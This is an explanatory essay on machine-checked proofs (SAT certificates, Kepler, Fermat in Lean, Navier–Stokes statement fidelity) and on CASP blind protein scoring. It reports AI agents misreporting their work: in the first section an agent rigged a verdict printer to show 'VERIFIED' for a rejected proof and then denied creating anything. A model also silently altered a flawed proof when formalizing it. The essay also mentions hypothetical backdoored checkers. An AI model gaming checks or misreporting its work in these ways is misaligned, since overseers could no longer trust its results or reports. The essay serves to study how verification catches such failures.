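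The work also exposed faults in established tools. A checker distributed with drat-trim accepted a "proof" that consisted of the empty clause with no hints. The solvers z3 and clasp sometimes reported that a problem had no solution when it had one.

The agents' own tests were poor evidence that their work was correct. One specification, for a step in translating programs into solver queries, failed four of six independent reviews. The agents' validation tool had reported complete success every time. In the fourth review, the reviewer got a false result accepted by exploiting a symbol that two parsers read differently.

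Philipp then planted defects to see which would get through. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the tools around them had six gaps. One agent, told to attack the system, changed the code that prints the verdict so that it printed "VERIFIED" for a rejected proof under a particular setting. The agent reported that it had created nothing. Philipp closed the gaps and repeated the tests, but notes that the results show only that the fixes stop those particular attacks.

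Philipp lists further limits. The project doesn't cover attacks on the hardware or operating system, and it still depends on several compilers being correct. No person read the parsers that the system relies on. For one parser, the agents' original tests missed 15 of 18 deliberately introduced errors, three of which could have led to a false result. Almost all the agents ran the same model, so an agent reviewing another's work may well have missed the same kinds of error. The 20 packages came from the project itself or from Philipp's earlier tutorial, so the perfect score on them doesn't show how well the system would do on other people's code.

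A specification can also permit behavior that nobody wants. The one for SAT certificates requires only that if the checker accepts a certificate for a formula, the formula has no solution. A checker that secretly copied its input elsewhere, or rejected valid certificates when it saw a hidden trigger, would still meet that requirement. Philipp did not build such a checker, but argues that none of the automated tests would catch one, so a person would have to notice what the specification leaves out.

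## Formalizing proofs that referees could not settle

A SAT solver records every step of its proof, so a checker can start checking it right away. Mathematicians write proofs for other mathematicians, leaving out steps that seem obvious and relying on results from earlier papers. Before a proof assistant can check such a proof, someone has to formalize it by writing out every step in a formal language. For a long proof, this used to take a team several years, so people did it only when they had a strong reason.

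Mathematicians have had different reasons for formalizing proofs. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, Thomas Hales wanted to convince others that his proof of the Kepler conjecture was correct, and Peter Scholze wanted to be sure of one of his own theorems. Terence Tao's team formalized a new result that nobody seriously doubted, just to show that it could be done.

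### How a formalization project works

The team first writes a blueprint, an informal version of the proof that gives far more detail than a journal article and breaks the argument into short lemmas. They can use the blueprint to draw a graph of which lemmas each result depends on. They also agree on formal definitions early, because people who define the same object differently will prove lemmas that don't fit together. They then state each lemma formally, with a placeholder where its proof will go. This lets them confirm that the main theorem follows from the lemmas before anyone has proved them.

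Contributors can now work on different lemmas at the same time, because a proof uses only the statements of earlier lemmas. *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2022) compares the definitions and lemma statements to a specification, and points out that a formal proof of any lemma helps the project no matter who produced it. The kernel checks each contribution, so the organizers can accept work from strangers. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that the mathematician becomes something like a program manager, while people around the world "fill the holes".

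The kernel doesn't protect the team from a badly chosen lemma. If a lemma is false, contributors waste time looking for a proof that doesn't exist. If it is true but too weak, the proofs that rely on it will fail.

The last stage is an audit, in which someone reruns all the proofs, confirms that no placeholders or unapproved axioms remain, and reads the definitions that the final statement depends on.

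### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler wrote that equal balls can't be packed more tightly than in the pyramids grocers make with oranges. Those pyramids fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Proving the conjecture requires showing that none of infinitely many possible arrangements is denser, and it had a history of failed proofs. Around 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang of Berkeley announced a proof, and Hales published counterexamples to his argument.

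In August 1998 Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of their own. It assumes that a denser packing exists and then rules out every form it could take:

1. Divide space into cells around the balls, and show that a denser packing must contain a ball whose close neighbors violate a certain inequality.
2. Describe the arrangement of those neighbors as a graph, and have a computer list every graph that could occur.
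3. For each graph, have a computer show that no real arrangement of balls matches it.

The argument also uses nearly a thousand other inequalities that only a computer could check. The text was about 300 pages long. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) counts more than 50,000 lines of code in Hales's programs and another 137,000 in Ferguson's, which independently repeated many of the calculations.

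The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to the proof, and much of the reviewing took place in a seminar at Eötvös University that ran for three years. Every specific claim the referees tested was essentially correct. But the proof's inequalities had little structure in common, so checking some of them gave only weak evidence that the others were correct. Hales recalls that the referees eventually quit from exhaustion. The full proof was published in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales and Ferguson submitted it, though the referees never completely certified it.

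### Rewriting the proof for a machine

Hales got frustrated with the wait and announced Flyspeck, a project to formalize the proof, in January 2003. He began by expanding the original text, but it grew to nearly 600 pages and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a different way of dividing space into cells, which needed longer computations but much less text. Hales rebuilt the proof around it. Each week he asked himself whether improving the mathematics or formalizing what he had would help more, and until shortly before the end the answer was improving the mathematics.

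The rewritten proof filled a book, which served as the blueprint for the formalization. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi shared the work. They gave each lemma a random seven-letter code so they could find it after the numbering changed. They were less careful about agreeing on definitions, and ended up with three slightly different libraries for handling lists. They also had two definitions of a planar graph (a graph that can be drawn without crossing lines), and had to prove how they were related.

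The computer calculations were harder to formalize than the text. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers, and a rounding error could make a false inequality look true. The team therefore used interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper bound for every quantity. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the method with the function x − arctan x. When x is between 1 and 2, arctan x is between about 0.785 and 1.108. Subtracting the bounds shows only that the function is between −0.11 and 1.22, which does not rule out negative values.

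A better method starts from the midpoint. At x = 1.5 the function is at least 0.517 and its slope is at most 0.693, and the slope changes at a rate of at most 0.5. No point in the range is more than 0.5 from the midpoint, so the function can't differ from its midpoint value by more than

0.5 × 0.693 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.5² ≈ 0.409.

It is therefore at least 0.108 throughout. If the bounds are still too wide to settle an inequality, the program splits the range and tries again on each part.

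For the third step of the proof, the team used certificates, which are multipliers that combine a system of inequalities into a contradiction. Suppose a graph could occur only if x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6 and x ≥ 5 were all true. Multiplying the second inequality by 1.42 and adding it to the first gives 2.42x ≤ 11.67, so x is at most 4.83, which contradicts x ≥ 5. An outside program found the multipliers, and HOL Light only had to multiply and add. Checking all 43,078 systems took about 15 hours.

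Checking the inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours in the summer of 2014, because HOL Light carries out all arithmetic as a chain of logical steps. Hales's ordinary program had taken about 10 hours. A second run at Radboud University that autumn gave identical results.

### What Flyspeck established

Flyspeck finished in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years and about half a million lines of code. Along the way, the team corrected hundreds of small errors and found a bug in the program that listed the graphs. The bug hadn't affected the 1998 proof, but it had caused the program to miss two graphs in an early draft of the blueprint.

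Only one significant error turned up, in the most technically difficult part of the text. The original proof assumed without complete justification that certain regions could be treated as simple polygons, and the repair took about a dozen pages. The gap came to light during work on the blueprint, when formalization of the text had barely begun. So at least some of the benefit came from people having to spell out the argument, not from the kernel.

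The team formalized a different proof from the one published in 2006, so they say they can't vouch for the 2006 proof or its code. The conjecture is still settled, because one valid proof is enough to establish it, even if the earlier one contains errors.

The formal proof has its own weak point. The Munich group listed the graphs in Isabelle, while the rest of the proof is in HOL Light, and no tool could transfer the result. Hales's team translated the statement by hand and added it to the HOL Light proof as an assumption. A copying mistake could invalidate the proof. Checking for one takes patience rather than mathematical insight, because the statement is the same in both systems and both lists of graphs come from one file.

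As part of the audit, Mark Adams replayed the main part of the proof in another program, HOL Zero, and Josef Urban and an anonymous referee each checked every part, including the long computation. The referees of the original proof could check only samples.

### Three other proofs that people doubted

The four-color theorem states that any flat map can be colored with four colors so that neighboring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check nearly 2,000 cases, and many mathematicians were uneasy about a proof that nobody could check by hand. Four other mathematicians published a simpler proof in the 1990s, with 633 cases and a program of under 3,000 lines. In 2005 Georges Gonthier formalized a version of the simpler proof in Rocq, including the computations. As with the Kepler conjecture, the formalized proof differed from the one that had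 raised doubts.

In December 2020 Scholze, a Fields medalist, asked Lean users to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved about "liquid" vector spaces, which are part of a new foundation for analysis. He had doubts about the proof, which was so intricate that he suspected no referee would go through it in detail. A team led by Johan Commelin checked the part that worried him most in about six months and finished the rest in July 2022, in a project that became known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. The theorem was correct, and the proof needed only small repairs.

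The third case is still unresolved. The abc conjecture is about sums a + b = c in which the three numbers have no common factor. The product of the different primes that divide a, b and c is usually larger than c, but not always. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30. According to the conjecture, for any exponent above 1, only finitely many sums have c larger than the product raised to that exponent.

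In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted about 500 pages that he said proved the abc conjecture, using his own "inter-universal Teichmüller theory", which few people could follow. 鹭羽 (2026), in *Claude一口气连破8大世纪猜想，横扫数论界*, recounts that Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week with him in Kyoto in 2018, then wrote a report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*. They argued that the proof of Corollary 3.12 has a gap that can't be repaired. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. A journal run by his own institute published the papers in 2021, but this did little to persuade the critics.

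A proof assistant can only check what someone has written out for it, and people who don't understand the disputed step can't write it out. This makes the dispute harder to settle by formalization than it looks. Two groups were trying to formalize the argument in 2026. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) presents formalization in Lean as a way to communicate the theory as well as to verify it, and includes "skeletal" code for the step that leads to Corollary 3.12. Such code can show how the parts of the argument are supposed to fit together, but it doesn't prove the step until someone fills in the missing proofs without assuming the point in dispute.

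The other group is Project LANA, which ZEN Mathematics Center (2026) announced in March after more than a year of workshops in four countries. Its members include Adam Topaz, who also worked on the Liquid Tensor Experiment. In July the group was still suspending judgment on whether Mochizuki's theory proves the conjecture, and had not ruled out a gap, according to ZEN Mathematics Center's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). The center also wants the project to build a Lean library for anabelian geometry, the field behind the theory, which would be useful whether or not the proof is correct.

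A different proof may settle the abc conjecture first. In December 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and a colleague, working closely with Claude, had proved it and solved several other famous problems in number theory, as Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports. Haberler's *Anthropic matematikçisi Levent Alpöge, Claude'la abc sanısını çözdüklerini iddia etti* (2026) adds that Alpöge shared 41 Lean files but had not yet published the proofs, so outsiders could not check them. Even a fully checked proof would not settle the argument over Corollary 3.12, because the conjecture can be true without Mochizuki's proof being valid.

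### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles repaired with Richard Taylor's help before publishing the proof in 1995. Mathematicians have studied the proof closely since then, and it was not in dispute when Anthropic set Claude to formalize it in August 2026.

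Anthropic reports that in the first, failed attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from a research group at Columbia University that keeps a shared graph of theorem statements. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia lab, explains that agents had been duplicating each other's work without the graph. The graph serves the same purpose for AI agents as the blueprint and lemma list did for Hales's collaborators.

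The top of the graph follows Wiles's argument. A counterexample to Fermat's claim would give an unusual curve called a Frey curve. A theorem of Barry Mazur shows that the curve has a property the later steps need. Wiles's method then shows that the curve corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric kind of function. Finally, a theorem of Kenneth Ribet turns that form into one of a type that doesn't exist. Agents split each of these steps into smaller statements, and those into smaller ones still.

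Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the agents' run started on August 7 and proved the last open statement on the evening of August 17. The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. People sometimes suggested priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote for the run was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents also drew on earlier human work, building on Mathlib and adapting 106 files from two other projects on Fermat's Last Theorem.

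Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and the timeline shows why this was worthwhile. On the last morning, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma because it had reasoned about one case instead of computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample. About an hour and a half before the end, an agent discovered that it had approved another false lemma because it had canceled a term on the wrong side of an equation. Neither mistake could have produced a false theorem, but each could have wasted hours of work.

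Prove2Me checks each proof separately and assumes the statements it relies on, so two theorems that relied on each other could both be marked as proved although neither had been. After the platform marked the theorem as proved, the team therefore recompiled everything outside the platform, then built it as a single Lean project that would fail if the proof used a placeholder or an extra axiom. The proof also passed Comparator and nanoda, the second kernel, which the team had modified slightly for speed.

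Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a project to formalize the theorem by a more modern route, ran Comparator himself and got the same result. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also looked for signs that the agents had exploited a bug in Lean. He had an AI agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, then inspected the roughly 100 it found. They defined a harmless shortcut, and he concluded that cheating was extremely unlikely.

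### How far the cost has fallen

Flyspeck's contributors produced about 25,000 lines per work-year, while Claude's agents produced more than a million a day. This comparison overstates the agents' output, because about a fifth of the lines in their proof files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project. Cost is a fairer measure. The run used about six billion output tokens (short pieces of text), which The Next Web prices at $300,000 using the public rate for a similar model. The estimate excludes input tokens and the failed attempts, and Anthropic's real costs may have been quite different. If a work-year costs $100,000, Flyspeck's labor would have cost about $2 million.

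AI systems have formalized other proofs besides that of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to a timeline on Lean's website, an AI system called Gauss had formalized the solution of the ball-packing problem in 24 dimensions by March 2026. After the Fermat run, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

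These were all established theorems with detailed written proofs, so the estimates of time and cost apply to translating an argument that experts already understand. We can't infer much from them about how long it would take to formalize one like Mochizuki's, where experts disagree about what the argument is.

### Certainty without explanation

How much certainty a formalization adds depends on how much doubt there was before. There was a lot of doubt about the proof of the Kepler conjecture, but very little about the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard writes on his blog, in Xena's *FLT* (2026), that he was already 99.9% sure of the Fermat proof and that mathematically the formalization "tells us essentially nothing", because it follows the early literature and adds no ideas. He was impressed, though, that AI agents could formalize thousands of pages in eleven days. He expects people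 to apply the same methods to newer research, including the Langlands program, a large area of number theory where he suspects that some published arguments are incomplete.

Some evidence already suggests that unformalized proofs need this kind of attention. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that three of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October were retracted because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code.

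Some projects also leave behind libraries that others can use. Flyspeck prompted much of HOL Light's library for geometry and analysis, though its members proved most of their lemmas only in the form they needed. Claude's code is harder to reuse. Many of its famous theorems cover only the cases that Fermat's Last Theorem requires, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. When the team moved the project to a newer version of Lean, 5,672 files needed individual repairs. Mathlib requires contributors to understand any AI-written code they submit, and it already had more than 2,600 submissions waiting, so it is likely to accept very little of this code without changes.

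Critics often complain that machine-checked proofs establish a theorem without explaining it. This is true of the Fermat code, which Anthropic published without comments and which Claude described as "not readable as mathematics". It is less true of the older projects, because people had to understand the arguments to formalize them. Scholze said that the formalization of his theorem taught him what made the proof work. Flyspeck's blueprint contains a new inequality about the neighbors of a single ball, which Hales also used to prove two other open conjectures in geometry.

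The lack of explanation doesn't matter much to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but mathematicians usually want an explanation too, because they hope to use the ideas elsewhere. Anthropic agrees that formal proofs should not replace readable ones. Buzzard's own project has £1 million in funding over five years, and he is continuing it partly because he promised a document that lets people explore the modern proof.

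## Making sure the proved statement is the intended one

When Lean accepts a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, its kernel has checked that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. The kernel can't check that this statement is Fermat's, because nothing in the file records what Fermat meant. Someone who knows the mathematics has to compare the formal statement with the intended claim, and the match between them is called statement fidelity. If they don't match, the proof establishes a different statement, and checking it with more kernels won't reveal the mismatch.

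*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the formal statement that the kernel checked, the theorem in the published paper, and the achievement claimed in announcements and headlines. Even when the formal statement and the published theorem match, the headline can mislead. Fast methods for multiplying two numbers of *n* binary digits take time proportional to n log n, and a campaign on Prove2Me, the platform behind the Fermat formalization, aims to find faster ones. In *ProofVMM*, Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) audited the campaign. One of its fully proved results is a method whose time grows no faster than n(log n)^(1−κ), where κ is 2^−129. This beats n log n, but for numbers with 10^80 digits the two formulas differ by less than one part in 10^38, so the theorem won't make multiplication noticeably faster on any computer.

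### Reading the formal Kepler statement

According to the Kepler conjecture, no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the grocers' pyramid. The formal statement that Hales and his collaborators proved looks quite different. In ordinary notation, it is that for every packing V there is a number *c* such that, for every r ≥ 1,

|V ∩ B(0, r)| ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

A reader can confirm without looking at the proof that this expresses the conjecture. V is the set of the balls' centers. Every ball has radius 1, so "packing" means that any two centers are at least 2 apart. The statement still covers equal balls of any other size, because scaling the whole arrangement doesn't change its density. B(0, r) is a spherical container of radius r, and the left side counts the centers inside it.

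A ball has volume 4π/3 and the container has volume 4πr³/3, so *N* balls fill N/r³ of the container. Dividing both sides by r³ therefore turns the inequality into a limit on density:

density ≤ π/√18 + c/r.

As the container grows, c/r shrinks to zero, which leaves π/√18. This is the pyramid's density, since the pyramid repeats in cubes of side 2√2, each containing the equivalent of four balls, and 4 × (4π/3) / (2√2)³ = π/√18.

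The error term cr² accounts for balls near the edge that stick out of the container. If *r* is 1 and one ball sits in the middle, the count is 1, but πr³/√18 is about 0.74. Hales reports an informal calculation that *c* = 24,373 works for every packing, which brings the error below one percentage point once *r* passes about 2.4 million.

The order of the words matters too. The statement has one *c* that works for every *r*. If it allowed a different *c* for each *r*, anyone could prove it in one line by choosing *c* large enough to cover the count, and the kernel would accept the proof. Hales's team kept the formal definition of volume out of the statement to give readers one less definition to check. They were also right to leave out any claim that the pyramid is the only best arrangement, because infinitely many others are equally dense.

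### How a statement goes wrong

A formal statement can look right and still miss the intended claim in several ways:

- **A symbol has a new meaning.** An earlier example made + mean multiplication and then proved that 1 + 0 = 0. Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, warns that code can also change how Lean converts between kinds of number. Among the natural numbers, for instance, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0, so converting the result to an integer afterwards gives 0 instead of −2.
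- **Nothing satisfies the assumptions.** Authors can declare variables and assumptions above a theorem, and Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, points out that these may contradict each other. If a file assumes a whole number *n* with n² = 2, the Riemann hypothesis follows, and so does its opposite.
- **A definition differs from the usual one.** Lean's square root of a negative number is 0. Mickus and Petkevičius use the rule that √(ab) is at most (a + b)/2 when *a* and *b* are not negative. In Lean the rule remains provable if the only condition is that a + b is not negative. With 10 and −1 it becomes 0 ≤ 4.5, although the ordinary claim has no meaning there.
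- **A weaker claim has a famous name.** If the same rule assumes that *a* and *b* are at least 1, it no longer covers 0.5 and 2. In the multiplication campaign, five of ten goals were marked "Proved", but two of the five covered only particular numerical cases of a general claim.

An AI system that writes both the statement and the proof can end up proving the wrong statement without any dishonesty. It usually fails to prove hard statements but succeeds when it has accidentally written an easy one, so the easy ones are more likely to reach a reader.

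### Two theorems about fluids that blow up

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In the official description of the prize problem, Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, they include a term for an outside force such as gravity. The problem has four versions, and a proof of any one would solve it:

- **A:** With no outside force, a fluid that fills all of space and starts smoothly stays smooth forever.
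- **B:** The same holds for a fluid whose motion repeats periodically in space.
- **C:** For some smooth start and some smooth outside force, a fluid that fills all of space has no solution that stays smooth forever.
- **D:** The same breakdown occurs in a periodic fluid.

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves C and derives D as a corollary. In its construction, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it within a bounded region. The fluid's speed grows without limit as time approaches 1, while its total kinetic energy stays bounded.

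Much of the difficulty comes from requiring the force to be smooth. It is easy to write down a flow that blows up and define the force as whatever makes the equations balance, but that force will usually become infinite too. A formal statement that omitted the smoothness requirement would therefore be far easier to prove. C is also an absence claim, since it rules out every smooth solution with bounded energy. One flow that blows up doesn't exclude the others, so the paper also has to show that any such solution would match this flow until the blow-up.

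C allows an outside force and A doesn't, so proving C does not refute A. After September, it was still possible that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. On November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, with heavy use of Claude, released a proof that such a fluid does not always stay smooth, even when it starts from a smooth flow confined to a bounded region. *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026), submitted the day before, gained an extra section to acknowledge the result. The new theorem shows that A is false, which OpenAI's theorem does not, and it also gives another proof of C, because zero is a smooth force.

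Both theorems have Lean proofs, and "Navier–Stokes blow-up, verified in Lean" describes either one. The opening sentence of Quanta Magazine's report on the September result mentions a "singularity" that resolves the prize problem, but no outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states the force, and the company says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) considers only complete solutions to the problem as officially described. Its rules also require that two years pass after publication and that mathematicians generally accept the solution, so a Lean proof alone wouldn't win the prize.

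### When Lean checks a different proof from the published one

A Lean proof of the right statement shows that the theorem is true, but not that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result.

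Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code. One lemma in the paper controls a function's derivatives using derivatives of the input up to four orders higher, but the closest Lean theorem needs five. In the part of the proof that excludes other solutions, the paper and the code bound the same pressure term with different formulas and by different methods. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. A reader can rely on the Lean proof for the blow-up theorem, but has to check the four-derivative lemma separately before using it elsewhere.

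They also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, because the general problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. People can still compare a particular theorem with its formal version, since the limit only rules out a program that works in all cases.

Other written proofs help with the argument itself. By the end of November, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) had reworked the forced case. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes the November paper on the unforced case as technically readable, with a broadly clear strategy, but says it needs a proper write-up.

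### OpenAI's ten results of August 2026

On August 1, OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An internal model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalized the results in Lean.

The Sienickis' audit of these results is small, and its two organizers took part in the reviews they summarize. They used AI to help write the summary. By August 27 the audit had collected 18 reports covering every result, but three results had only one report each. The reports list no confirmed error in any main result, but most reviewers did not check every step. One reviewer asked for a major revision of the paper on Ehrhart's conjecture, which concerns the volume of certain convex shapes, because several steps were too compressed to verify.

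An early review reported an error in a result about games with many rounds. The formula used the probability of losing a round, which the manuscript marked with a bar over a letter. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the reviewer was criticizing a formula that used the probability of winning. The organizers withdrew the objection after they looked at the typeset page.

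Later theorems provide a different kind of evidence. One of OpenAI's results is that it is computationally hard to find a point of an *n*-dimensional grid whose distance from a target is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the shortest possible. Song later proved the same for factors just below n^(1/8). In 1,000 dimensions, the factors are about 1.02 and almost 2.4. If getting within a factor of 2.4 is hard, getting within 1.02 is hard too. Song's theorem therefore supports OpenAI's conclusion even if OpenAI's proof has a gap, provided both use the same definitions and assumptions.

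The match is less close for Connes's rigidity conjecture, the claim that two different groups of a certain type never produce the same von Neumann algebra (a structure built from a group). Zhou, working separately with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found two groups that do, which confirms that the conjecture is false. But OpenAI's theorem gives an infinite family of such groups, and Zhou's pair doesn't confirm that stronger claim. Two later papers built new examples using the method from another OpenAI result, a construction of "non-sofic" groups, and their authors had to work through how the method operates to do so.

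### Reviewing statements when there are too many proofs

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October are too many for this kind of attention. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) single out one manuscript that has a Lean proof. It lowers the exponent for multiplying *n*-by-*n* matrices to 9/4, compared with 3 for the schoolbook method. For the 560 manuscripts without a Lean proof, a reader has to check the whole argument as well as the theorem's statement. Fountoulakis and colleagues also counted new public code repositories that mention Lean 4 or its library. The number rose from about 60 a month in early 2024 to almost 3,000 in September 2026, partly because coding agents create them.

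A statement usually takes far less reading to review than its proof. The Kepler statement is one formula plus a definition of packing, and its proof is about half a million lines long. The Fermat statement is one line, and its proof is 13 million lines. Rute notes that in an AI-written proof of the strong prime number theorem, which precisely estimates the number of primes below a given number, the statement needed just one definition from outside Lean's library.

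Reviewers need to read the final statement, every definition it depends on, and any lemma that still lacks a proof. Mickus and Petkevičius explain that the rest can go unread because, once the kernel has accepted a complete proof, a strange lemma inside it can't make the final theorem false. For example, Lean can prove that log(x/x) is 0 even when *x* is 0, because it sets both 0/0 and log 0 to 0. This looks wrong but does no harm to a theorem whose own statement is sound.

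Checking the definitions can be most of the work of checking a statement. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof, about 43.1 million lines long, of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, so its statement requires much more checking than that of Fermat's Last Theorem. In December 2025 a public collection of open problems in Lean had more than 4,000 lines of supporting material outside the main library.

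For large AI-written projects, Rute suggests extracting the main theorem and its definitions into a short file for a person to inspect. Authors can also prove test theorems about a new definition, as the Liquid Tensor Experiment did, to show that it picks out the intended object and nothing else. In a discussion Rute started, Timothy Chow considers famous open problems easier to handle than obscure lemmas in preprints, for which an ordinary referee may be unable to tell whether the Lean version matches the written one.

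Careful statements matter even more when the Lean proof comes before the explanation. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes researchers now using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up. Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which Tao lists alongside the November fluid results, came out as an enormous Lean proof with no paper. Until others work out its strategy, the statement is the easiest part for people to check.

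The framework for the Sienickis' project asks reviewers to declare what they checked, what they left unchecked, any conflict of interest and any substantial help from AI. Mickus and Petkevičius recommend writing down the original claim's variables, assumptions and conclusion, then having a person compare the Lean version with that record. They allow AI models to do a first pass, but cite a test in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash approved as faithful were weaker than the original. GPT-6 Sol approved no weakened statements in that test, but it recognized only 52.4% of the claims that had been formalized correctly.

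## Scoring protein predictions against unpublished experiments

Mathematicians can settle a theorem by logic, but a protein's shape has to be measured. Protein scientists therefore test their methods with blind predictions, submitted before the predictor can know the answer. They have done this every two years since 1994 in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, where a program compares each prediction with the laboratory's measurement.

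### Why experts can't judge a structure by looking at it

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, and most chains are a few hundred amino acids long. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but the chain's folded shape largely determines what the protein does. A predictor is given the order as a string of letters and has to predict the position of every atom.

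A protein chain has far too many possible shapes to try them all. If each of the 99 links in a chain of 100 amino acids could point in only three directions, the chain would have 3^99 shapes, or about 10^47. An expert can reject some of these at a glance, for instance because two atoms occupy the same space, but many wrong shapes contain no visible mistake. Miao and Westhof warn in *RNA-Puzzles in the AI era* that in RNA, another chain molecule that folds, a plausible path for the chain can also hide a wrong arrangement of its distant parts.

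Software isn't much better at telling good structures from bad ones. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) had AI coding agents predict protein structures and tested how well they could choose between their own attempts. Feedback from Rosetta, a long-established modeling program, identified the better of two attempts only slightly more often than random guessing would. Specialists have a milder version of this problem. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, a review of the 2024 round, found that most groups were still weak at ranking their own models.

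### A round of CASP

The organizers first ask laboratories to suggest structures they are about to solve. For CASP17, the 2026 round, the organizers asked for structures that laboratories expected to make public before September, and took suggestions until July 10 (CASP, 2026). Because the laboratories supply the targets, entrants can't fill the test with proteins that suit their method.

CASP's organizers release the amino-acid sequences between late April and the end of July. Some entrants are expert groups, who may use any knowledge they have. Others are servers, which are programs that answer automatically and typically have about three days to do so. CASP also ranks the servers separately, which stops a team from presenting weeks of human work as a program's output.

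Many proteins work in complexes of several chains. In 2026 the CASP organizers released these targets twice, first without and then with the stoichiometry, the number of copies of each chain. *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) reports that knowing the stoichiometry helps a lot, but a biologist studying a new complex may not know it. If CASP ran only the second stage, the methods would look more useful to that biologist than they are.

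Each group can submit up to five models of a target and must name one as its first choice. Without a limit, a group could submit thousands of models and take credit for the closest, just as a program's HumanEval score rises with the number of attempts. Five attempts still leave some room for luck, so CASP ranks groups by their first choices and, separately, by their best models. Partway through the 2026 season, CASP (2026) had received 25,945 models, including 5,668 first choices, or about 4.6 models per first choice, so most groups were using nearly all their attempts.

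The laboratory's structure has to stay unpublished until the deadline, or entrants could copy it. For RNA and DNA, the organizers planned a shorter prediction period in 2026, because laboratories can now obtain some of those structures quickly.

Before scoring, the assessors divide many targets into evaluation units, usually domains, which are compact parts of a chain that fold more or less on their own. Suppose a protein has two domains of equal size, and a prediction gets both right but the angle between them wrong. If a program lays the whole prediction over the real structure, only one domain can line up, and the prediction looks half wrong. Scoring the domains separately shows that both are correct. Separate scores also show when a prediction gets a familiar domain right but an unfamiliar one wrong.

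Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures. They can't compete in the part of the contest they assess, and entrants may not contact them directly. The assessors may add new measures, but where possible they also apply those from the previous round, so that people don't mistake a change of measure for progress.

Entrants must describe their methods in an abstract to be recognized by the assessors or give a talk at the conference. CASP publishes all the predictions and numerical scores, so outsiders can repeat the comparison once the experimental structures are public. This is a useful safeguard because Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaFold and is one of the companies with most at stake, has close ties to CASP. DeepMind's John Jumper sits on CASP's scientific advisory board, and the company agreed in 2025 to fund CASP for about a year, according to a STAT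 news report that boboviz (2025) copied to an online forum. Outsiders can recompute a score, but they would find it harder to tell whether the choice of targets or categories favored anyone.

### How GDT_TS works

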